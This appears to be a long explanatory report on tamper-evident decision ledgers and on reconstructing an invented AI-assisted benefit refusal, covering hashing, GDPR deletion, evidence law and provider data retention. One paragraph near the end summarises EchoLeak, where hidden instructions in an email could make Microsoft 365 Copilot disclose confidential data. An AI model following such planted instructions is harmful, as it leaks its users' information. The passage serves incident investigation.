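An office can build these protections itself or buy some of them. A ledger database is an ordinary database with a built-in hash chain or Merkle tree. A transparency service, run by another organisation, records signed statements and returns receipts for them. A public blockchain is a ledger that many independent computers maintain without a single operator.

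| | Whom the reviewer must trust | Main cost | If the supplier closes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write-once storage | The operator and whoever controls the settings | Storage, including data that nobody can delete early | The office must copy the files, and the copy doesn't prove that the originals were unchanged |
| Ledger database | The operator, unless outsiders hold anchors | Moving the ledger and adapting the claims system | The office must export the entries and proofs in a form that other software can check |
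| Transparency service | The service, or its witnesses | Fees or running costs, which are small if the office submits only roots | Old receipts still work if the reviewer has the service's public key |
| Public blockchain | No single operator, but most of the network's computing power or stake | A fee for each anchor, which can vary sharply | There is no single supplier, but the network could decline |

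When the office has to keep records for 39 months, it matters whether the supplier will keep its service running that long. Amazon launched a ledger database called QLDB in 2019 and closed it on 31 July 2025, so customers who still needed their records had to move them. A blockchain run by a small group can also close. Maersk and IBM shut down TradeLens, a shipping platform on a private blockchain, in early 2023.

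Putting whole entries on a public blockchain would be a mistake, since the office could never erase them. The office would need to publish only a root, which can cover any number of decisions. Even then, a blockchain adds little if the office can find two outside witnesses whom claimants trust.

For an office of this size, a reasonable design would be an ordinary database with a Merkle tree, a copy in write-once storage, and the tree's root hash sent every hour to at least two outside parties. The write-once copy makes deletion difficult, while the root hashes held outside reveal changes by anyone, including the office. This design needs little computing power because the volume is so low. Even Crosby and Wallach's 2009 prototype could add 1,750 events a second on a single processor core.

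### The state of the SCITT standards

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards, is standardising transparency services under the name Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency, and Trust (SCITT). *An Architecture for Trustworthy and Transparent Digital Supply Chains* (Birkholz, Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues, 2026) describes the overall design. An organisation signs a statement and sends it to a service, which checks the signature and its own admission rules, records the statement and returns a receipt containing an inclusion proof. The paper compares this to having a document notarised.

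Under the IETF architecture, the benefit office could submit a hash instead of a sensitive document, and it could register the same statement with more than one service in case one closed. The architecture also requires each service to show the same sequence of statements to everyone with access to its record. It doesn't specify how, so a buyer still has to ask about witnesses. Birkholz and colleagues warn that a signature may fail to verify after its expiry date even though the signed item is still valid. The office should therefore keep the keys, certificates and receipts it would need in 2029 to check a signature from 2026.

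The architecture became a Proposed Standard, the first level of the IETF's standards track, in June 2026. The rest was still in progress in late November, according to the working group's document page, *Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency, and Trust (scitt)*. The standard interface for submitting statements and fetching receipts was with the editors who prepare documents for publication. The IETF's steering group was due to consider one receipt format on 17 December, and the working group had just posted a first draft of another.

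The architecture's use cases come from software supply chains, where a statement might certify that a program has passed a security test. An office could also apply it to decisions about people, but the working group has not published a format for them. More than a dozen of the 39 related documents on the page concern AI systems or agents, including a proposal on decision provenance that its author revised on 17 November. These are individual proposals, which almost anyone can submit, and the group has not adopted them. An office can use the published SCITT architecture now, but it has to define the contents of a benefit-decision statement itself.

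## Missing, false and erased entries

If every hash and outside root matches, the reviewer of the benefit claim knows that nobody has changed the ledger since the office lodged those roots. But the office may have left out some decisions or recorded false details. Its clock may have been wrong, or a model other than the named one may have produced the recommendation. The office may also have shown another reviewer a different ledger. Each of these problems has a partial remedy, which usually requires someone outside the office.

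### Finding decisions that have no entry

The office can look for missing entries by comparing the ledger with a count of something else that every decision produces. If a printing company posted 40,000 decision letters for March and the ledger has 39,988 entries for that month, the office has 12 cases to explain. They are only 0.03 percent of the total, but they may not be a random sample, since a decision that somebody wanted to hide would be among them.

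Comparing totals is a start, but errors can cancel out. If the ledger also contained 12 entries for dummy claims that the office uses for testing, both totals would be 40,000 and nobody would notice the problem. The office should therefore match letters to entries by decision number. In this example, it might find the following:

| What the office finds | Cases | What it should do |
|---|---|---|
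| The company posted the same letter twice | 6 | Note the duplicates |
| Caseworkers decided on paper while the claims system was down | 3 | Add entries now, marked as late |
| The server failed before it saved the entry | 2 | Rebuild the entries from the case files, mark them as late and repair the fault |
| No explanation | 1 | Find out who handled the case and whether someone suppressed the entry |

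The letter count used to check the ledger has to come from a separate system. If the claims system produced both, a decision that bypassed it would be missing from both, and the totals would still match. The printing company can provide a separate count through its invoice, since it has its own software and staff. But if ledger entries trigger the letters, even that count won't reveal missing entries, because a decision without an entry would produce no letter.

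Some decisions may produce no letter. The office can also compare its records with bank payments, but a refusal doesn't lead to a payment. To catch an unrecorded refusal, the office can check that every claim it received is decided, withdrawn or still open.

Sequence numbers can reveal a missing entry sooner. The claims system should issue the number when the caseworker opens the claim, before anyone knows the outcome, so that a refusal that later disappears leaves a gap. Beshane's prototype will not restart if its numbering has a gap, but it assigns each number only after the software has made its decision, so a request that vanishes before then leaves no gap. Earlier numbering will also produce many gaps with innocent causes, such as a claimant withdrawing, and each needs a short closing entry. Decisions made on paper get no number, so the numbering can't show that one is missing.

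The claimant can hold evidence too. Besides the ledger's latest root, the letter of 4 March could include a signed receipt with the decision number and the entry's hash. If the office later denied having the entry, she could use the receipt to challenge that denial. The receipt protects only people who receive a letter and keep it.

### Entries that were false from the start

Nakrani states that his ledger software assumes entries are truthful when they are recorded. If the claims system wrongly records that the caseworker opened payslip B, the chain will protect that false entry just as it would a true one.

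The best remedy is independent capture, in which a second system records the same event from its own observation. For example, the document store logs a read when it supplies a file, so an entry about opening payslip B should have a matching read. If there is no matching read, one of the records is wrong. This check only works if the store observes the read itself, because if it copies a message from the claims system, the two records will agree regardless of what happened. There are also some facts that no second system can observe, such as whether the caseworker's stated reason was sincere.

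The office can use a trusted timestamp as evidence of when an entry was made. An outside authority receives the entry's hash, adds the time from its own clock and signs both. EU law presumes that a "qualified" timestamp, which comes from a supervised provider, gives the correct date and time. A timestamp of 09:14:53 on 3 March would show that the office did not write the entry in October.

A timestamp shows only the latest time the office could have written an entry. To show the earliest, the office can include a value in the entry that nobody could have known before, such as the root that another city published at 09:00. With a timestamp of 09:14:53, this shows that the office wrote the entry between 09:00 and 09:14:53, but the caseworker could still have made the decision the day before.

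If the office has shown reviewers different histories, they can find out only by comparing the anchors they hold, which outside witnesses can do automatically. The anchors will match if the office omitted the same decision from every copy, so comparing them won't reveal the omission.

### Proving which model ran

The entry for 3 March names model-a-2026-01 because the office's software wrote that name. Beshane's prototype also accepts whatever model name the calling program supplies. An earlier version included a cryptographic proof, which Beshane removed because it had no connection to the system's work. The remaining signature shows that a trusted key signed a statement, but it cannot show that a model ran as described.

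One stronger method is attestation. A processor loads the model into a protected area, computes a hash of the software and model weights, and signs the result with a key that the manufacturer can vouch for. The reviewer compares that hash with the hash of the approved version. In tests of Nvidia's H100 processors published in 2024, the protected mode slowed typical language-model requests by less than 7 percent.

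The reviewer then has to trust the chip's manufacturer and whoever has physical access to the server. In October 2025, academic researchers extracted attestation keys from modern server processors with equipment costing less than $1,000. A remote intruder could not do this, but the company hosting the model might.

The other method is a zero-knowledge proof, a mathematical proof that a particular calculation gave a particular result. The supplier commits to the model's weights in advance, and the reviewer can check the proof without seeing the weights or trusting the hardware. This method takes much more computation. A system called zkLLM, published in 2024, took up to 15 minutes to prove one run of a model with 13 billion parameters, while the assistant's call to its model took 3.70 seconds. At 15 minutes each, 40,000 claims a month would take 10,000 hours of processing, or about 14 graphics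 processors running continuously.

Proof systems have improved since then, but many commercial models are far larger than 13 billion parameters, so proving every decision is still unrealistic for most offices. Proving only the disputed ones would take much less computation. However, these systems usually replace the model's floating-point numbers with whole numbers, so the converted model may not behave exactly like the one in use. Neither attestation nor a proof would show that the assistant had read the wrong payslip, because the intended model can still be given the wrong document.

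### Why a hash does not hide an income

When the retention period ends in June 2029, the office has to delete the claimant's data from a ledger designed to reveal deletions. If the office removed the entry's content, nobody could recalculate its hash, and the chain would appear damaged. The office could instead store only hashes of the data in the chain and keep the data elsewhere, although an income is short enough for someone to guess from a plain hash.

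Suppose the ledger contains the hash of a monthly income in whole euros, from 0 to 10,000. A laptop that computes a million hashes a second can hash all 10,001 possible values in about a hundredth of a second and find the one that matches. Anyone with that list of hashes could then look up every other claimant's income.

The random value that the office adds before hashing, called a salt, prevents this if it is long enough:

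c = H(r ‖ m)

Here m is the income, r is the salt and c is the commitment, the value that goes into the chain. A 256-bit salt has 2²⁵⁶ possible values, far too many to try. The office can later prove that the income was 2,600 euros by revealing m and r. It must store r away from the chain, because anyone who knows r can find the income in at most 10,001 guesses.

A keyed hash uses a secret key instead of a salt. One key for the whole ledger is easier to manage, but two claimants with the same income would have the same hash in the chain. Destroying that key for one claimant would also leave the office unable to check everyone else's data. A separate salt or key for each entry avoids both problems.

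### Deleting the content and keeping the chain

With this design, the chain contains only commitments, while the content and salts are in an ordinary database. To delete the refusal, the office erases its content and salt. The commitment stays in the chain, so a reviewer can still check the entries around it.

The office may be unable to delete entries early from the write-once copy of the ledger. Instead, it can encrypt each entry with a separate key before copying it, then destroy that key when the retention period ends. It has to destroy every copy of the key, including those in backups, because the entry stays readable if one copy remains.

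The office should also record the deletion, with the sequence number, the date and the retention rule that applied. Without that record, a reviewer in 2030 could not tell an expired entry from one someone had removed to hide a mistake.

It is less certain whether these methods satisfy the GDPR. The closest official guidance is *Guidelines on processing of personal data through blockchain technologies* (2026), adopted in final form on 7 July by the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's data-protection authorities. Part of the guidance does not apply to a chain that a single organisation runs for itself, like the benefit office's, but the EDPB notes that the protective measures in the guidelines could be useful for any blockchain containing personal data.

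The EDPB does not accept technical impossibility as an excuse for breaking the GDPR, and an organisation that has not planned for deletion may have to delete the whole chain. Encrypted data and salted or keyed hashes are still personal data. Once the office destroys the key or salt, nobody should be able to link what remains to the claimant, provided the key never leaked and the algorithm remains secure. The EDPB warns that even perfect encryption will eventually stop protecting the data if a chain lasts indefinitely.

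The guidelines are more favourable to "perfectly hiding" commitments, which reveal nothing even to someone with unlimited computing power. The salted hash above does not meet that standard. A Pedersen commitment does:

C = gᵐhʳ

Here g and h are fixed public values in a suitable mathematical group, and r is again random. Every possible income has some r that gives the same C, so once the office has erased m and r, guessing cannot recover the income. But the office could claim a different income if it could calculate the r that fits, which is infeasible today but would be possible with a large quantum computer. No commitment can protect unconditionally against both guessing and lying.

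The guidance is also hard to apply to hashes. The EDPB recommends keyed hashes and commitments when an organisation has to put personal data on a chain, but later in the same text it advises against storing personal data there in plain, encrypted or hashed form, because it is so hard to erase or correct. Some respondents to the public consultation wanted the EDPB to officially recognise that particular cryptographic methods fully comply. The EDPB (2026) did not do so, and said most of the critical comments rested on misunderstandings of the GDPR or fell outside the EDPB's remit. The law firm Slaughter and May found very few changes from the 2025 draft in its summary, *EDPB finalises guidelines on GDPR and blockchain*.

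Outside witnesses also may not hold personal data. In *EDPS v SRB* (C-413/23 P), decided in September 2025, the Court of Justice held that pseudonymised data are not personal data for everyone in all circumstances. Their status can depend on whether the recipient can realistically identify the person. A witness that receives only roots, each covering many salted entries, has a good argument that it holds no personal data. The office's argument is much weaker while it still has the salts.

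Corrections are easier, because the EDPB accepts that a later entry cancelling an earlier one can sometimes satisfy the right to have wrong data corrected, even though the earlier entry stays visible. That should suit the benefit case, where the reviewer needs to see that the office once relied on the figure of 2,600 euros.

### The Horizon cases

A court may accept that a computer record is genuine and still have to decide whether it is accurate. The Horizon cases in the UK show how badly that decision can go wrong. Horizon was accounting software, with no AI, that Fujitsu supplied to the Post Office. It showed money missing from branches whose managers, called subpostmasters, had taken nothing.

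According to Mayer Brown's *Technology in disputes* (2025), courts convicted more than 900 subpostmasters of theft, fraud and false accounting between 1999 and 2015 on evidence from the Horizon software. An Act of Parliament quashed most of the convictions in May 2024. Lloyd's *Post Office scandal* reports that compensation for 14,000 people had passed £1.7 billion by 30 September 2026. The government has announced an independent investigation into the software that branches used before Horizon.

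For years, the Post Office denied that anyone could change a branch's accounts remotely. In December 2019, the High Court found in *Bates v Post Office* that Fujitsu staff could insert or alter transactions without the subpostmaster's knowledge. Some insertions could appear to come from the branch. A hash chain would not have solved this, because it would have protected inserted transactions in the same way as real ones. The courts needed a separate record of what Fujitsu's staff did with their access.

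Fujitsu also kept a database of known faults, the Known Error Log, which the Post Office resisted disclosing in the civil case. In April 2021, the Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions because the Post Office had failed to investigate and disclose problems with Horizon's reliability. An office that relies on a decision ledger should therefore be ready to disclose its fault records too, which in the benefit case would include the failed index refresh of 2 March.

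Defendants also had to contend with English courts' presumption that a computer was working correctly unless there is evidence that it wasn't. *Recommendations for the probity of computer evidence* (Institute of Advanced Legal Studies, 2020) explains that this rule comes from a presumption about mechanical instruments, and that the Law Commission, which advises on law reform, made clear in 1997 that it included computers. If the defence shows that the software may have malfunctioned, the party relying on the evidence has to prove that the software worked, according to the EWI, a professional body for expert witnesses.

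Presuming that a machine worked is reasonable in principle, since a trial shouldn't have to begin with proof that every clock and calculator did. But whoever runs the system usually holds the evidence of a fault. A subpostmaster, for example, could see an unexplained shortfall but not the Known Error Log.

### Reform in the UK

In January 2025, the Ministry of Justice's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025) sought views on changing the presumption in criminal cases in England and Wales. According to Mayer Brown, its proposals would keep the presumption, and the question was whether to exclude some kinds of evidence from it. The EWI notes that the ministry wanted any reform to cover evidence that software generates, including AI output, but not evidence that a device merely captures or records.

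The distinction between recorded data and data generated by software would be difficult to apply to a decision ledger. The same entry contains the time of the caseworker's click, which is recorded, and the assistant's reading of 2,600 euros, which is generated by software. Horizon's shortfalls are also hard to classify, because the software calculated them from transactions it had recorded, and some of those records were wrong.

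The call for evidence closed in April 2025. In September 2026, the ministry's page still gave no outcome, so the presumption appears to remain in force. Solicitors Journal's *Reimagining access to justice in a digital age* calls for urgent reform and points to a software fault in the courts' own service that caused evidence to be lost, overwritten or apparently lost.

The presumption would not apply to the benefit case, which is set in a country that uses the euro. Judges in many European countries can decide how much weight to give a record. A judge there could give the ledger more weight because outsiders held its roots and the letters matched its entries, and less if the office refused to disclose its faults.

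### The proposed US rule

In US federal courts, a party can authenticate machine output under Rule 901(b)(9) of the Federal Rules of Evidence by describing the process that produced it and showing that the process gives an accurate result. Rule 902(14) lets a qualified person certify a copy of electronic data, typically by matching its hash to the original's. The certificate shows that the copy matches the original, which may itself be false.

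The proposed Rule 707 would add a reliability test for machine-generated evidence that would count as expert testimony if a person gave it. A party offering such evidence without an expert would have to show that it would help the court, that it was based on sufficient facts or data, and that it came from reliable methods, reliably applied. Simple instruments such as thermometers would be exempt. At present, a party usually has to show only that such evidence is relevant and authentic, according to National Law Review's *Ai Forensic Tools* (2026).

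For a US agency with a similar ledger, whether the rule applied would depend on what the agency was trying to prove. The rule might apply if the agency used the assistant's output as evidence that the claimant earned 2,600 euros. It probably would not apply if the agency wanted to prove only that the caseworker saw that figure on screen, because then it would not matter whether the assistant had read the figure correctly.

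National Law Review's *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules* describes an objection from the American Association for Justice, a lawyers' group, that the proposal could make routine evidence such as location data and surveillance footage harder to use. Other critics object that it would not help when a party denies having used AI. The cost of experts is also a concern, especially for someone challenging a benefit refusal. But without any reliability test, that person might have nobody to cross-examine about a machine's conclusion.

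The proposal has stalled. It drew more than 70 written comments, and on 7 May 2026 the advisory committee on evidence declined to send it forward, according to Mondaq's *Federal Evidence Rulemaking On AI Hits Pause*. That month, Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated that any version was more than three years from taking effect. In June, the committee above it returned the proposal for further study. The advisory committee heard from experts again on 15 October, and Baker Botts' *Existing Rules, Emerging Changes* (2026) reports that the panellists struggled to separate "AI-generated" evidence from ordinary uses of software. According to Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest*, officials are "inching toward mothballing" the project.

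## Reconstructing one decision, step by step

Appeals officers usually settle complaints about benefit refusals using the office's own records, and few complaints reach a court. In the invented benefit case, the officer has three months from 12 October to reply. The order of the steps matters because a careless early step can destroy evidence needed later.

### Suspending deletion and fixing the question

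The reviewer should suspend deletion on the day the complaint arrives. The hold should cover the claim's own file and also records that span thousands of claims, such as the audit log, the settings of the indexing job, and the approvals and waivers for the assistant, because the explanation may lie in those. In the example, without a hold, the office would delete its remaining automatic logs on 3 March 2027. If the reviewer replies in January and the claimant appeals in February, that would happen during the court case.

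The hold should also cover any records the assistant's supplier has. Nobody should rebuild the search index or open the claim in the live assistant until the reviewer has copied the current settings, because either action could overwrite the state the reviewer needs to examine.

Next, the reviewer writes down what the investigation has to answer. "Was the complaint justified?" is too vague. These questions are better:

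- Was the refusal right, given the evidence the office held at 09:14:52 on 3 March?
- If it was wrong, what caused the mistake?
- Did the office follow its own conditions for using the assistant?

Stating the exact time keeps the reviewer from judging the decision on later evidence. A payslip that arrived on 4 March might entitle the claimant to a new decision, but it would not make the old one a mistake. The claimant's money depends only on whether the refusal was right, so the office should correct a wrong refusal as soon as the reviewer knows it was wrong, even if finding the cause takes another month.

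### Finding every entry that bears on the claim

When the caseworker opens the claim, the claims system creates the correlation identifier 7c1e and sends it to the assistant with the request. The assistant passes it to the document store, and each program writes it in its own records. Web software often sends such identifiers in a header, a labelled field sent with each request. The World Wide Web Consortium's Trace Context standard defines a header for this called `traceparent`.

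A search for 7c1e returns the ledger entry, the assistant's read of payslip A (the older one) and the refusal. It misses the upload of payslip B (the corrected one) and the failed index refresh, because neither was part of that request. To find them, the reviewer also has to search by the claim number, which leads to the upload, and by the index version in the ledger entry, which leads to the jobs that built the index.

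If the programs did not share an identifier, the reviewer has to match entries by account, document and time. Matching by time alone is risky because the office decides a claim about every 15 seconds in working hours. If the clocks agree only to within 2 seconds, the reviewer has to search a 4-second window, which has about a 23 percent chance of containing at least one other decision, assuming decisions arrive at random. If the clocks could be 30 seconds apart, the window would contain four other decisions on average.

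The document's name usually resolves this, since payslip A belongs to only one claim. The reviewer should still mark the match as an inference and explain it in a ledger note, so that the next reader can check the reasoning.

### Integrity, clocks and one timeline

Before relying on the entries, the reviewer checks them against the roots that outsiders hold, including the one in the claimant's letter of 4 March. The reviewer also checks that payslip B still has the hash 41d8 and looks for any decision on the claim that has no entry. If a check fails, the reviewer can still use the record but needs a second source for anything taken from it.

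The next step is to compare the systems' clocks, and the best way to compare two clocks is to find an event that both systems recorded. Suppose the assistant's server recorded that it requested a file at 09:14:00.10 and received it at 09:14:00.30, while the document store recorded the same read at 09:14:03.20. The read must have happened between the request and the reply, so the store's clock was between 2.90 and 3.10 seconds ahead of the server's.

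The reviewer can stop once the remaining timing error is too small to change the order of any events that matter. Payslip B arrived more than seven and a half hours before the refresh failed, so neither an error of a few seconds nor a one-hour time zone mistake would change their order. The one-hour mistake is easy to make because local time moved from UTC+1 to UTC+2 on 29 March, between the decision and the complaint.

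The combined timeline looks like this:

| Time (UTC+1) | Event | Record |
|---|---|---|
| 12 February | Payslip A arrives | Ledger |
| 1 March, 18:22:10 | Payslip B arrives as a correction | Audit log and ledger |
| 2 March, 02:00:07 | Index refresh fails | Audit log |
| 3 March, 02:00:05 | Index refresh succeeds but skips payslip B | Audit log for the success; job settings for the skip |
| 3 March, 09:14:00 | Assistant opens payslip A | Audit log and ledger |
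| 3 March, 09:14:04 | Summary appears on the caseworker's screen | Ledger |
| 3 March, 09:14:52 | Caseworker refuses the claim | Audit log and ledger |
| 4 March | Office sends the letter | Ledger and the claimant's copy |
| 2 April | Office deletes the trace | Retention settings |

### The versions in force and the caseworker's screen

The ledger entry records the deployment as D-12, and the reviewer uses that ID to find the shared copies of prompt 14 and the other settings. The reviewer also checks the audit log for changes made to D-12 shortly before the decision.

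The indexing job needs the same care. In March, it picked up only documents uploaded since the last scheduled run, so if a refresh failed, the next one did not pick up the documents it had missed. Suppose that on 15 June the supplier changed the job to pick up every document not yet indexed, however old. A reviewer who relied on the October settings would wrongly conclude that any documents missed in March were indexed at the next refresh.

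The reviewer must also use the edition of the rule in force on 3 March. It set an income limit of 2,200 euros a month, and payslip B gives an income of 1,900, so the claimant was under the limit. Before granting the benefit, the reviewer should check the other conditions, because an office that refuses a claim on income may not have checked them. The reviewer should also ask the employer whether the correction is genuine, since a matching hash shows only that the file is the same. In this example, the employer confirms the correction and the claimant meets the other conditions, so she was eligible and the office owes her benefit from 1 March.

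The reviewer reconstructs what the caseworker saw by filling version 6 of the summary screen with the stored values. The reviewer should ask the caseworker what they remember before showing them this screen, because seeing it could influence their memory.

If approval AP-9 did require caseworkers to open the payslip and no waiver was in force, the office broke its own condition. But following the condition might not have helped. The link on the summary screen led to both payslips, but a caseworker who opened only payslip A would have seen the same 2,600 euros.

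### Testing rival causes

The audit log and the ledger rule out most of the explanations that seemed possible in October: that the upload failed or was misfiled, that payslip B was misread, and that the caseworker missed something on the summary screen.

The remaining explanation is that the assistant opened the wrong document, for which there are several possible reasons. The failed refresh may have kept payslip B out of the index, the search may have found both payslips and put the older one first, or the prompt may have told the assistant to use the first payslip it found. The reviewer can rule out the last reason by reading prompt 14. The deleted trace might have shown which of the other two was correct, if it had included the list of documents the search returned.

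The audit log can be used for another test. If the refresh was to blame, the assistant should also have missed everything else that claimants uploaded between the refresh on 1 March and the failed one on 2 March. If the search merely preferred older payslips, the assistant should have opened at least some of those documents. Suppose claimants uploaded 1,900 documents in that period. The log shows that the assistant opened none of them before the supplier changed the job on 15 June, and began opening them the next day. Over the same months, it opened about nine in ten documents from neighbouring days. This is very hard to explain unless the whole batch was missing from the index.

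The reviewer can then mark each finding as recorded, inferred or unknown. A finding is recorded if an entry that passed the integrity check directly supports it, although the entry could still have been false when someone wrote it. The reviewer should state the assumption behind each inferred finding.

| Finding | Status | Basis or gap |
|---|---|---|
| Payslip B was in the document store from 1 March | Recorded | Audit log and ledger |
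| The assistant opened only payslip A | Recorded | Audit log and ledger |
| The caseworker opened no documents | Recorded | Ledger; the audit log has no read by that account |
| The claimant was eligible | Inferred | Assumes that the employer's confirmation is correct |
| The failed refresh kept payslip B out of the index | Inferred | Assumes that payslip B was no different from the rest of the batch |
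| The office broke its condition for using the assistant | Inferred | Assumes that the list of waivers is complete |
| What the search returned for this claim | Unknown | The office deleted the trace |
| Why the refresh failed | Unknown | The office deleted the job's error messages with its other telemetry |
| What the caseworker considered in the 48 seconds | Unknown | No system could record it |

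Rerunning the assistant can't fill these gaps.

### Finding the other claims

The claimant complained, but most people with the same problem probably didn't, so the office should start from the 1,900 documents rather than from complaints. It should also extend the deletion hold to every claim those documents belong to.

Suppose the documents belong to 1,100 claims, and the office decided 800 of those with the assistant's help before 15 June. In most of the 800, the missing document would have changed nothing, for example because it was a second copy, but in 120 it replaced or contradicted something the assistant used. When staff apply the rule again, 45 results change, including the refusal that led to the complaint. The office had wrongly refused or underpaid 29 claimants and overpaid 16. A search limited to refusals would have missed all the overpayments and some of the underpayments.

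The office should also look for other failed refreshes, since each one before 15 June left a similar gap. Its automatic logs go back only one year, so they won't show failures before October 2025. Even when the nightly refresh works, the assistant will miss a document uploaded on the day of the decision, such as a payslip that arrives at 08:00 when the office decides at 14:00. The June change didn't fix this, so the claims system should compare the documents listed in the file with those the assistant opened, and warn the caseworker when they differ.

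### What happens with one record missing

In the benefit case, the reviewer had a ledger and an audit log but no trace. The table compares this with cases where a different record is missing. In those cases, we assume the office kept the trace, including the list of documents the search returned.

| Question | No trace (the benefit case) | No audit log | No ledger |
|---|---|---|---|
| What did the office decide? | Answered | Answered | Only that the status changed to "refused", unless someone kept the letter |
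| On which evidence? | Answered | Answered | Which file the assistant opened, but not the figure it read |
| Which model and configuration? | Answered, from the ledger alone | Answered, but not who last changed them | Model and assistant version, but not the prompt version |
| Under which rule? | Answered | Answered | Unanswered; the reviewer can only infer the edition from the date |
| What did the human see and do? | Answered, apart from what they took in | Answered, but without a second record | What they opened and saved, but not what they saw |
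| Who authorised the system? | Answered, through AP-9 | Answered, through AP-9 | Unanswered for this claim, since nothing links it to the approval |
| Is the record intact? | Answered | Answered for the ledger | Answered only if the audit log has its own protection |
| Why did the assistant miss payslip B? | Inferred | The search didn't return it, but the reason is unknown | Answered |

Without the ledger, the reviewer could explain the technical fault better than in the actual case, but could not say which rule the office had applied or what it had shown the caseworker. The reviewer could correct this claim in an afternoon without the audit log, but the office might never learn of the failed refresh or the other 44 wrong results.

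These results depend on where the fault was. If a gateway had silently switched the claim to a weaker model, losing the trace could have mattered most. If the assistant had been right and the caseworker had typed the wrong figure, the ledger alone would have answered nearly every question.

### Sorting causes by where they arise

An investigation that stops at the failed refresh would overlook the missing check on the document list. Ezell and colleagues offer a way to avoid this in their 2025 framework for incidents involving AI agents. They treat an incident as the result of a chain of causes and sort those causes into three categories:

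- *System factors* are features of the agent that stay the same wherever people use it, such as its training data, its standing instructions and its scaffolding, the code around the model.
- *Contextual factors* are the conditions of a particular use, such as an unclear task, a broken tool, or information that the agent can't reach.
- *Cognitive errors* are visible failures to notice, understand, decide or act correctly. The term does not imply that the agent thinks like a person.

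The failed refresh was a contextual factor, because it made payslip B unavailable to the assistant. The missing check was a system factor, because the scaffolding accepted whatever the search returned. The assistant made no clear cognitive error, because it correctly read the only payslip it had. If it had received both and used the older one, that would have been an error of observation or understanding, and repairing the index would not have prevented it.

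To test these possibilities, investigators need activity logs of the agent's inputs, reasoning and actions, and system documentation that includes a history of changes. They also need to know each tool's version, the errors it produced, and its state before, during and after the agent used it. In the benefit claim, nobody had saved the state of the search index.

In Ezell and colleagues' mapping, tool information helps identify only contextual factors, and change histories help identify only system factors. The agent's reasoning, actions and log timestamps help identify both, as well as cognitive errors. An office with excellent documentation but no activity logs can therefore say very little about cognitive errors unless it reruns the model.

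The framework's example is EchoLeak, a flaw in the Microsoft 365 Copilot assistant that researchers reported and Microsoft fixed. An attacker could send a user an email with hidden instructions, and Copilot might then disclose confidential information without the user doing anything. The scaffolding had failed to catch the instructions or the outgoing data, and the attacker's email was in an inbox that Copilot could read. But the public notices omitted the logs, the reasoning and the design of the defences, so outsiders could not tell whether Copilot had mistaken the hidden instructions for a user's request or had recognised them as malicious and followed them anyway. Nor could they judge how well the fix worked.

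The framework is a useful checklist, but Ezell and colleagues do not test whether it helps investigators reach better conclusions or agree more often. It also concentrates on the agent, so a caseworker who confirms a refusal without opening a document doesn't fit easily into any of the categories. Ezell and colleagues mention an aviation scheme, the Human Factors Analysis and Classification System, which has separate levels for poor supervision and for an organisation's processes. The benefit office would need something similar to examine why its staff worked so fast.

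### Records that other organisations hold

The city office bought its assistant from a software company, which probably rents the model from another company. Piernot observes in *Who is responsible when the AI is wrong?* that the organisation that has to explain a decision often lacks the evidence to do so. Companies that connect their software to an AI service often log its inputs and outputs, but not the model version, the prompt or the retrieved documents.

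Model providers keep some of this material, mainly to detect misuse. Anthropic's *How long do you store my organization’s data?* sets out the company's standard terms for business customers, and OpenAI, Microsoft and Google publish their own. The terms below are dated between May and November 2026.

| Provider | What it keeps by default | Main exceptions |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI API | Logs for detecting abuse, which may contain prompts and responses, for up to 30 days | Longer if the law requires it or to prevent harm; some features store content until the customer deletes it |
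| Anthropic API | Inputs and outputs, for up to 30 days | Up to 2 years for content that its systems flag as a violation, and up to 7 years for the safety scores |
| Microsoft Foundry | A sample of prompts and outputs for human review, if its systems detect signs of abuse | None for customers with approval for modified monitoring; some features store content in the customer's own account |
| Google Cloud | Prompts that it logs to monitor abuse, for up to 90 days | None for customers with a Master Agreement |

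Under terms like these, a provider would have deleted the prompt of 3 March by 2 April, or by 1 June at the latest. The longer retention periods for flagged content wouldn't help, because a wrong benefit refusal doesn't look like misuse. A complaint after 223 days would come long after the deletion, so the office or its supplier has to save the prompt and response at the time.

Some customers have zero-retention contracts. According to OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), the company does not keep an eligible customer's prompts or responses after processing a request, and the customer uses its own records to investigate any safety alert. Anthropic offers a similar arrangement but still keeps the results of its safety checks. Zero retention is a sensible choice for a benefit office because it keeps claimants' incomes out of another company's storage, but no copy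 of the content will exist unless the office saves one. Ezell and colleagues accept that a full investigation may be impossible in such cases.

The office should also save proof of its settings. Microsoft, for example, lets approved customers confirm that storage for abuse monitoring is off by checking for a `ContentLogging` value of "false". Under its terms, OpenAI can notify a customer in writing that a particular model is no longer eligible for zero retention, so an arrangement that was in force in March may have ended by October.

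Retention terms for the most capable models changed repeatedly in 2026. From 9 June, Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* required 30 days' retention for its Mythos-class models, even for customers whose data it previously did not retain, because some attacks can be detected only across many requests. In August, OpenAI instead previewed automated checks that look for patterns across requests without giving its staff access to the content (Axios, *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs*, 2026).

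Anthropic then moved in the same direction, announcing in September in *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* that customers would be able to store the data in their own cloud accounts. Metz reports in *Anthropic introduces zero data retention option for firms using advanced AI* that customers still have to keep prompts and responses for 30 days but will hold their own encryption keys. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (2026), the system entered public beta in late November, and neither Anthropic nor its cloud partners keep a copy after the transfer.

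Anthropic designed this storage for security, but it could also help with reconstruction. An office that already has to keep exact prompts and responses for 30 days could keep the ones from benefit decisions for the full 39 months, if it can match them to claims and has a lawful reason to hold them. It would still need to record the rule, the screen and the caseworker's actions separately.

### Getting access by contract

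The records that would have helped most in the benefit case, the job's error messages and the search results, belong to the assistant's supplier if it runs the software on its own servers. The office can't rely on goodwill seven months later, especially if the records show that the supplier was at fault. Its contract should require the supplier to:

- send the office the prompt, the search results and the response for each claim on the day of the decision
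- include the office's correlation identifier in every entry
- announce changes to models, prompts, filters and indexing before they take effect, and keep the old settings
- suspend deletion within one working day of a notice from the office
- deliver its remaining entries for a named claim within ten working days, in a format that the office can read
- allow an independent reviewer to inspect confidential settings
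- impose the same duties on its own suppliers, and hand over the records when the contract ends.

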